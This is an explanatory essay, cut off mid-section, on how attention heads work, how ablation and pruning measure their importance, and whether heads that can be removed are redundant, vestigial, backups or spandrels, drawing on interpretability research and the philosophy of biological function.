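# Whether redundant and vestigial attention heads in trained transformers are functional

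## How an attention head works and how it is switched off

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Attention heads do much of a transformer's work by moving information from earlier parts of a text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still commonly study, has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has more than 16,000, with 128 in each of 126 layers. Researchers know fairly precisely what some heads do. They have also found heads that seem idle, heads whose removal barely hurts performance, and a few that make the right answer less likely. Judging whether such a head is useful, or is a spare, a leftover or an accident of training, requires some understanding of how heads operate.

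### From text to loss

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token, it gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that entry would fit as the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, using the cross-entropy loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines this loss as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of one half.

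Gradient descent adjusts all the model's weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the average loss. Two common additions also affect the final weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient updates offset the shrinkage. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step, which discourages the model from depending on any single one.

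A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP takes a rescaled copy of the vector as input and adds its output to the original. The vector after the last layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and all these outputs, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later one adds its negative. The model then rescales this sum and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce the logits. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and recent work such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still starts from it.

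### One head, step by step

Take one head at position i, where the residual stream holds the vector xᵢ. The head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From xᵢ it computes a query. From the vector at every position j up to and including i it computes a key and a value:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

The score between position i and position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d:

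sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A softmax over the positions turns the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ. The head mixes the values in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by its output matrix. With the sum running over all positions j ≤ i, its output at position i is

hᵢ = (Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

In the original 2017 transformer, the residual vector had 512 entries, while each head's queries, keys and values had 64. Each head therefore worked in a small subspace of the residual stream, and W_O expanded its 64-entry output back to 512 so that the model could add it to the stream.

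Software usually stacks the mixtures from all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's mixture by its own block of that matrix and adding the results. Heads in the same layer therefore do not depend on one another, and an experimenter can remove a single hᵢ without changing the others.

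A head cannot attend to nothing, because the softmax makes its attention weights positive and makes them sum to one. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while three scores of −50 give weights of a third each. However, a head can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which makes hᵢ close to zero as well. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads using certain tokens as a resting position of this kind, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) connects this pattern, now known as an attention sink, with heads that can be pruned.

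Multiplying out the formulas shows that the four matrices act only in pairs. The score depends on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The output depends on the product W_V W_O, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head outputs once it attends to a given token. One can see how separate the two circuits are by recording the attention weights in one run of the model and holding them fixed in a second run. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

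Separating the QK and OV circuits also produces mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit directs attention to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its OV circuit acts on the source token "keep" alone, so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. As a result, the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues think this is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, and in some sense a bug. Even a useful head can produce some output that is only an unavoidable by-product of the useful part.

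### Two heads that work as a pair

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that has picked up the repetition should predict "sat". Two heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, its QK circuit directs attention to the token before, and its OV circuit copies information about that token into the current position. The residual stream at "sat" then contains the information that "cat" came just before. The later head is an induction head. At the second "cat", its query matches keys that encode "preceded by cat", so it attends to "sat". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of the token it attends to. At the first "cat", there was no earlier occurrence to match. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues examined, an induction head in that situation attends to the first token and contributes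 nothing.

An induction head's rule works for any pair of tokens, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The paper also notes that one-layer models never develop induction heads, because an induction head has to read the output of another head in an earlier layer.

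### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To find out whether a head matters, researchers replace its output during a run and measure what changes. This is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the head's output hᵢ with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from a run on a different text.

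A head's output can be split into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later components rely on the average as a constant, zeroing the head breaks them even though the head was passing on no information about the current text. The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses an average over 29 training tasks when measuring few-shot performance, and an average over natural text when measuring ordinary loss.

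In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do damage. It deletes information the head was carrying, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an output taken from a text about Paris may push the model towards "France" in a sentence about a cat. To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resample ablation. Most of the damage the usual methods measured on this task therefore came from the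 replacement itself, so a large drop in performance after ablation is weaker evidence that a head matters than it looks. The choice of replacement sometimes matters less. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 per cent, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3 per cent.

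A cruder error is to ablate something other than the intended head. Huang (2026) audited existing code for *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* and found a routine that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct routine. The two routines' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

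### Direct effect and total effect

The final vector is a sum, so each head contributes an identifiable share of the correct token's logit. This share is the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compute it by multiplying the head's output by that token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling held fixed. The total effect is the whole change in the model's output when one ablates the head and reruns everything downstream on the altered stream.

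A head's direct contribution to a logit can differ considerably from the effect of removing the head. In an invented example, head A adds 2.0 to the logit of "sat", head B in a later layer adds 0.5, and everything else adds 4.0. The only serious competitor, "slept", has a logit of 5.0 throughout. Replacing A's output with zeros changes B's query, because B computes it from a residual stream that used to contain A's output. B's attention then shifts towards "sat", and its contribution rises to 1.7. The logit of "sat" therefore falls by 0.8 rather than 2.0, from 6.5 to 5.7, and remains above that of "slept".

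| Contribution to the logit of "sat" | Intact model | A ablated, B held fixed | A ablated, B free to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Logit of "sat" | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Loss in nats | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The direct effect of A is 2.0, but ablating A lowers the logit by only 0.8. If B had stayed the same, the loss would have risen by 0.77 nats and "slept" would have become the top prediction. The loss actually rises by 0.20 nats, and a test that checked only the top word would detect no change. Huang gives a real case of the same risk, in which GPT-2 small gets 99.5 per cent of the copying task right. Near that ceiling, its confidence can fall a good deal without changing any answer.

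A head's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. A previous-token head may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "sat", but ablating it leaves the induction head without a matching key, so the prediction still suffers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts, however, and found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a part should remove its own contribution and also disrupt any later parts that depend on it. Later layers were making up part of the loss, which is now called self-repair, even though the model had been trained without dropout and so had no practice in coping with missing parts.

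### Heads that cost little to remove

Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task. The text shows four unrelated words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn, picked the five whose removal did the most damage on half of the examples, and measured them again on the other half. Removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its typical probability by about a third. For heads drawn at random, the average drop was 0.029 nats, or about 3 per cent. These results do not establish what the five heads are for. The evidence that they matter more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was weak in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274).

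Larger models behave in much the same way. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads at random, performance on GSM8K fell by about 6 per cent, with a spread nearly as large as the drop, and performance on seven other tests changed by less than 3 per cent. Removing five heads chosen for their importance to GSM8K lowered performance by about 40 per cent on that test and 1 per cent on general tasks. Pruning experiments, which delete many heads permanently, give similar results. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an unresolved tension between heads with specialised jobs and heads that the model can do without.

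An experimenter can delete many of the heads in a trained transformer, one at a time, and the loss barely changes. This is surprising at first, because gradient descent repeatedly adjusted every head's weights to lower the loss, and weight decay, where training includes it, shrinks any weight that the gradient does not maintain.

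## What it means to call a head functional, redundant, vestigial or a spandrel

Calling a head functional can mean that it changes the model's output, that this change lowers the loss on the training distribution (the kind of text the model learned from), or that the lower loss explains why the head formed or persisted during training. A head whose removal barely raises the loss may be functional in one of these senses and not in another.

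### Effect, benefit and history

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and p₋ₕ the probabilities after ablating head h. The head has an effect if p and p₋ₕ differ. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The head's benefit is

B(h) = L₋ₕ − L

where L is the intact model's average loss on the training distribution and L₋ₕ is the average loss after the ablation. If B(h) is positive the head helps, and if it is negative the head does harm. No such formula captures a head's history, which depends on the gradients it received during training. Two heads with identical final weights could have different histories.

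The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) separates effect from benefit in the same way, for single connections in a one-layer model. One strong connection links the token "IN" to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so the connection raises the loss whenever it changes the output. However, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful and had roughly ten times the effect of any harmful one, so a large effect was some evidence of benefit in that model.

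Three invented heads show how effect, benefit and history come apart.

Head P affects the model's predictions but has no net benefit. Without it, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.50 at every position. With it, the probability is 0.55 at half the positions and 0.45 at the other half. P lowers the loss by 0.095 nats where the probability is higher and raises it by 0.105 nats where the probability is lower, so it raises the average loss by 0.005 nats.

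A head can help a model even if that benefit does not explain the head's weights. For example, an engineer might freeze head Q at its random starting values and train the rest of the model around it. If later layers learn to use Q's output, ablating Q might then raise the loss by 0.02 nats, even though training never changed Q's weights.

The reason a head formed can differ from the reason it persists. Head R, for example, once helped the model but no longer does. The model was trained without weight decay, and early in training R learned to raise the score of any word that had already appeared. Another head then learned a more precise rule, and an MLP that reads R's output learned to cancel it. Ablating R now changes nothing. R's earlier benefit explains how it got its weights, but it has kept them only because nothing in training changes them.

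Whether a head is beneficial also depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". It found "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output, and two heads that lower that name's score. Those two heads look harmful on this task, but Wang and colleagues speculated that they might help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. If so, the heads could be beneficial across the training distribution even though they hurt performance on this task.

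### Causal roles and selected effects

Philosophers of biology have long argued over what makes pumping blood the function of the heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes two main kinds of answer.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps to explain how the body delivers oxygen. This causal-role account doesn't depend on a part's history, and it also applies to the pistons in a car. It allows a part to have a function in producing a disease. It also implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function rather than malfunctions, a consequence that Cummins accepts.

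Interpretability researchers usually use "function" to mean something close to a causal role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a component's functional role in terms of what activates it and what happens afterwards. A component must have an effect to have a causal role, and if the capacity in question is predicting the training text well, the effect must improve that prediction.

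Ablating a head does not by itself show what the head does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

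In the other family of accounts, a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) retells Christopher Boorse's counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function.

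An attention head could persist in a similar way. If the softmax gives one token nearly all of a head's attention, almost no gradient passes back through it to the query and key weights. The attention pattern could then survive because it shrinks the gradients that would change it, whether or not it lowers the loss.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others tied functions more narrowly to natural selection, defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. These selected-effect accounts exclude lucky benefits, such as the nose holding up glasses. They also allow for malfunction, since a trait can have a function because of its history even if it can't perform it now.

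### Spandrels

Some useful parts did not arise for the use they now have. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates this with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its central dome rests on rounded arches that meet at right angles, which unavoidably leaves four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but the mosaics of evangelists in them fit so well that one might think the spaces were made to hold them.

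Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists who divided organisms into traits and devised a story about the usefulness of each. When one story failed, they often replaced it with another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin conceded that *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something. But those legs were reduced versions of longer ancestral limbs, and they may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of the head and hind legs. That use would not explain why the front legs became small.

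Dividing an organism into traits can mislead. The human chin, Gould and Lewontin's example, results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw and is not a separate unit with its own explanation. Dividing a transformer into attention heads can mislead in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that heads often do not correspond neatly to functional roles. A single head may contain parts of several mechanisms, and a mechanism may be spread across several heads.

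Gould and Lewontin's paper remains controversial. Queller (1995) called it a polemic and thought other biologists had effectively answered its arguments. One can still accept that by-products exist without accepting Gould and Lewontin's view of how much selection explains.

A by-product can also become useful later. Gould and Lewontin cite work by the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher on a pattern of diverging lines found in many mollusc shells. The pattern probably comes from the way the shell grows and often has no apparent use. Some clams with the pattern in their colouring live buried, where nothing can see it. In one flattened clam, however, the pattern forms translucent windows, and symbiotic algae grow beneath them. In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for this kind of change, in which a trait acquires a use it did not originally evolve for.

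### How far gradient descent resembles evolution

Butlin argues that learning can create functions much as natural selection does. Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. On this view, a head can have a selected-effect function and fail to perform it.

One difficulty is that natural selection acts on a population of reproducing organisms, while training usually changes a single model. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of reproduction, so an activity can be a function if it helped its bearer outlast others in a population. Synapses in a brain could qualify. Critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. In a later paper, Garson recalls answering that such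 rocks do not form a population, because they do not affect one another's survival. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down.

Heads in the same model compete in the sense that they affect one another's training. Once head A predicts a token well, the loss on that token is small, and so is the gradient that would have trained head B to predict it. But the number of heads stays fixed throughout training, and only the patterns in their weights appear and disappear.

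Garson discusses Brandon Conley's suggestion that synapses can have functions without forming a population. A part can have a "derived" function if the mechanism that produced it has the function of making such parts. For a head, that mechanism would be the training algorithm, which engineers designed to lower the loss. This seems to fit heads better than treating them as a population, although it makes a head's function depend on the algorithm's.

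Even if the idea of function carries over, gradient descent should leave different by-products and leftovers from those of evolution:

- **Correction.** Natural selection acts largely on whole organisms, so a harmful feature can spread along with a helpful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every weight and makes all the adjustments at each step. A harmful effect is therefore hard to sustain if the model could remove it without losing something useful.
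- **Chance.** Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with a selective advantage s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established. For an advantage of 1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. Gradient descent does not have to wait for a favourable mutation to appear and survive, although the random choice of training text at each step can still obscure a weak gradient.
- **Small steps.** A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the weights, while ablation removes a whole head. Removing a head could lower the loss even though every small change to its weights would raise it. Gradient descent could then leave a harmful head in place.
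- **Upkeep.** A body part uses energy even when it is idle. An idle head adds nothing to the loss, so without weight decay or a similar penalty, training has no direct reason to remove it.

Gradient descent can still produce by-products when one set of weights has several effects, as with the head that raises both "keep in mind" and "keep in bay". In the tiny model that the Transformer Circuits Thread describes, the residual stream has only 256 entries, and 2.9 million parameters determine about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, so training cannot set each connection separately. The harmful link from "IN" to "utions" appears to be a by-product of this compression. Most of the connections matter very little, since removing the least effective 70 per cent of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. This is good evidence for spandrels among individual connections,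 but it does not show that a whole head can be one.

If a by-product starts to lower the loss, the gradient can begin to maintain it at the next step. It still arose by accident, but it now remains partly because it lowers the loss.

### Seven readings of a puzzling head

The table gives seven ways to interpret a head whose role is unclear. "Loss" means average loss on the training distribution.

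| Reading | What the head does in the finished model | What the label implies about its history | Loss if only this head is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working mechanism | Does something that lowers the loss | Training built or kept it for that benefit | Rises |
| Redundant copy | Makes a useful contribution that other components also supply | Nothing | Rises little, if at all |
| Backup | Contributes little, but takes over part of another head's work when that head is ablated | Nothing | Hardly changes |
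| Malfunctioning backup | Can take over from another head, but also fires while that head is working, at a cost | Strictly, training favoured the ability to take over | Falls |
| Vestige | No longer does its earlier useful work | It once lowered the loss | Hardly changes |
| Spandrel | Anything, including useful work | It arose as a by-product of something else | Can rise, fall or stay the same |
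| Never-trained capacity | Nothing useful | Training never gave it a use | Hardly changes |

Removing one head at a time cannot distinguish between these readings, since four of them predict almost no change. Testing heads singly can also hide a large shared benefit. Suppose removing either one of two redundant heads raises the loss by 0.001 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.30 nats. Each head seems almost worthless when tested alone, even though the model depends heavily on having at least one of them.

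Some of the readings exclude each other. A head cannot be both a vestige, which once did useful work, and never-trained capacity, which never did. It also cannot be both a redundant copy and a backup on the same texts, because a redundant copy contributes in the intact model and a backup contributes little. A head could, however, be a backup on one kind of text and a working mechanism on another. The researcher Aryaman Arora made a similar suggestion in an online discussion, that backup heads may have other main functions and just happen to be useful on the task under study.

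Other labels can apply to the same head because one describes its origin and the other what it does now. A spandrel is also a working mechanism if training now maintains it for its benefit. A spandrel can also be a backup if its ability to take over is a by-product of some other job. A vestige can be a backup if a better head displaced it and it still responds when someone ablates the better one. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares vestigial features of neural networks to the human tailbone, but a displaced head may retain more of its old ability than that comparison suggests.

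### The malfunctioning backup

The malfunctioning backup is a hypothesis with no known published source. Such a head would take over part of another head's work when the other head is ablated, but it would also be active when the other head is working, and removing it from the intact model would lower the loss on the training distribution. A head that lowers performance only on a chosen task does not qualify.

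Training could produce such a head if the head lowers the loss when other parts of the model are missing. In an invented example, training switches head A off at one step in ten. Head M lowers the loss by 0.20 nats when A is off and raises it by 0.01 nats when A is on. On average, M lowers the loss by 0.011 nats (0.020 − 0.009), so training favours keeping it. In the finished model A is always on, so removing M would lower the loss by 0.01 nats. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered values rather than whole heads, so any such pressure in a real model would be less direct.

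"Malfunction" is arguably the wrong word for M, because M does what training rewarded it for. The small harm it does comes with protection against losing A. M would malfunction in the strict, selected-effect sense if training had favoured a head that stayed inactive while A was working, and M did not. We would then have to explain why gradient descent did not correct the fault. Perhaps the same weights make M take over when A is lost and misfire when A is working, or training ended too soon.

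The closest known case is in the name-completion task. Wang and colleagues identified backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are ablated, and some of these backup heads copy the wrong name even in the intact model. That fits the first two conditions. However, they measured performance only on this task, so we can't tell from their results whether removing these heads would lower the loss on ordinary text.

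*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the two heads that lower the right name's score help make up for ablated name movers by a different mechanism from the backup heads, although the shared effect may also make them look like malfunctioning backups.

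## Redundant heads and what pruning shows

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or faster. Two 2019 papers showed that pruning can remove many of a transformer's attention heads with little drop in performance, but this does not by itself show that most heads are useless. Both papers studied translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They reported results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

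### The 2019 experiments

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in trained models without retraining. Their English-to-French model had six encoder layers with 16 heads each and scored 36.05 BLEU. They removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU.

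Reducing a single layer to its best head made little difference to performance in most layers. The exception was the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which lets the decoder read the source sentence. Keeping only one head there lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

Removing heads from the whole model at once did more damage. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number ξₕ, equal to 1 in the intact model, and ranked the heads by how steeply the loss L changed with it:

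Iₕ = E |∂L / ∂ξₕ|

Here E is the average over a set of texts. They deleted the lowest-ranked heads first. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads without noticeable harm. BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40 per cent. Performance fell sharply beyond those points. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50 to 60 per cent.

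Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned encoder heads from a trained English-to-Russian model while continuing to train it. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads a gate that could switch it off and added a penalty on the number of open gates. The encoder's weights could adapt as heads were removed, while the decoder's stayed fixed. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score with only 10 encoder heads left. On film and television subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with four left. The last heads to be pruned had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

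Some of these functions moved between heads during pruning, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. The result from Voita and colleagues therefore shows how few heads an encoder needs after it has adapted to pruning. It doesn't show that the other 38 did nothing in the original model. Michel and colleagues came closer to testing that by removing heads without changing the remaining weights, and they found that far fewer could be removed.

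Summaries sometimes overstate these results. Kadem and Zheng write in a review that Michel and colleagues removed 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads, but the original figures are 40 to 60 per cent.

Both papers also contain evidence that heads a trained model can do without may have been needed earlier in training. Voita and colleagues pruned their WMT model from 144 attention heads to 26, and its score fell from 29.6 to 28.90 BLEU. A model trained from random weights with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at different points in training. When they removed heads during the first two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the BLEU score.

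### Pruning current language models

Recent studies usually report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss in nats. Adding one nat to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

By this measure, current language models tolerate less head pruning than the 2019 results might suggest, at least without retraining. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which heads to remove. For LLaMA-3-8B, the best perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.1 with 12.5 per cent of the heads removed, 17.7 with 25 per cent and 47.9 with 50 per cent. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports 7.71 on the same dataset for the intact Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative. The two evaluations may differ, but the comparison suggests that removing even one head in eight makes the model's predictions substantially worse.

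The effect of pruning depends heavily on which heads are removed. With 50 per cent of heads removed, the selection methods that Dewage and colleagues tested left LLaMA-3-8B with perplexities ranging from 48 to about 20,000. Selection also matters when whole self-attention layers are deleted, as in *GatePrune* (2025). With 10 to 16 layers removed by its method, perplexity rose only from 5.60 to 6.93, while deleting layers at random raised it to the hundreds or thousands. Brief retraining brought heavily pruned models close to their original perplexity, so here too a model that can adapt needs less attention than the same model with its weights frozen.

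Whether heads appear redundant also depends on the test. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed the quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads that attended most to the first token. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, an increase in loss of almost one nat per token. A rival method kept perplexity down to 10.75 but scored only 57.2 per cent on the multiple-choice tests, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which measure a study reports.

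### From removable to useless

The inference from "removable" to "useless" needs three premises:

1. Removing the head barely changes some measured score.
2. That score reflects everything the head might be useful for.
3. A head contributes only as much as the model loses when that head alone is missing.

There is good evidence that the first premise holds for many heads. The other two are much weaker.

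Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, show that one score does not cover everything. They fitted on-off gates to the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text. Using the gates to remove 729 heads improved perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing 729 heads at random raised it to 146.82. Fitting the gates to Wikipedia may have tuned the model to that kind of writing, which would explain part of the gain.

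They also collected 5,540 passages from the training data that the model could recite, meaning that it produced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. After the pruning, it could recite only 473. The average gap between the model's top choice and the runner-up fell from 7.68 logits to 3.86 on these passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on passages it had not memorised. So heads that made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia were, as a group, helping it to recall other text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro fitted the gates to a different benchmark, they got a different set of removable heads.

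Reciting training text may be undesirable in a finished product, but it lowers the training loss, which could explain why a head that does it persists. A pruning study would have to measure loss across the full training distribution to rule out such benefits.

### Two heads with the same evidence

The third premise fails even if the score is perfect. Suppose heads X and Y both respond to evidence for the right next token, which has one plausible alternative. The rest of the model gives the right token a lead of 0.43 logits, and X and Y each add 4.2 logits to that lead. With two candidates, a lead of m logits gives a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

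| Heads present | Lead of the right token | Loss in nats | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 8.83 | 0.00 | – |
| Y only | 4.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| X only | 4.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With B again standing for benefit, the interaction term is the cost of removing both heads minus the sum of the separate costs:

B(X, Y) − B(X) − B(Y) = 0.50 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.48 nats

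Almost all of the benefit is in the interaction. An interaction of zero would mean the heads' benefits add up. A negative interaction would mean each head depends on the other. For example, if a previous-token head and an induction head are useful only together, removing either might raise the loss by 0.50 nats, and removing both would also raise it by 0.50, which gives an interaction of −0.50.

In this example, ablating X or Y doesn't change what any other component adds to the logits, so the effect is separate from compensation by later components. It arises because the loss flattens out once the model is confident. The first 4.2 logits reduce the loss by 0.49 nats, and the next 4.2 reduce it by 0.01.

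Removing X first raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and then removing Y raises it by another 0.49. Reversing the order swaps these values, although neither head's weights have changed. It is therefore misleading to call X redundant in itself, since the model can lose either head with little effect as long as the other stays.

Testing pairs can still miss redundancy. If a third head supplied the same evidence, removing any two would raise the loss by only 0.01 nats, and the heads' full benefit would show up only when all three were removed. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 possible pairs of heads and about 178 million possible trios, so testing them all is impractical. Shortcuts such as ranking heads by the slope of the loss have the same weakness. With X and Y both present, the loss is nearly flat, so both get low scores, and pruning based on a single ranking of the intact model could remove both. This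 is one possible reason why pruning often seems harmless up to a point and then suddenly damages the model.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer attended back to the code. The intact model got 84.3 per cent of the answers right. Removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points. Removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

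Overlap of this kind seems to be common in larger models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) put an adjustable gate on every head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards keeping heads and once towards removing them. They counted a head as irrelevant to a task if its gate opened under the first push and closed under the second. About 63 per cent of heads were irrelevant to a set of grammar tasks, 65 per cent to common-sense questions and 39 per cent to mathematics.

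However, which heads were irrelevant changed from run to run. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times with different random seeds, and 84 per cent of heads helped or hurt in at least one run. On the grammar tasks, no more than 1.5 per cent of any model's heads helped in every run. Some of this variation could be noise in the fitting, but Nam and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the models contain several small groups of heads, with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. On this interpretation, whether a head matters depends on which group the gates preserved.

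### Why a model might have several induction heads

Induction heads are useful for studying redundancy because their job is well understood and many models have more than one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a matching task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of those characters. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could succeed only by using the examples in that sequence. It reached 99.99 per cent accuracy.

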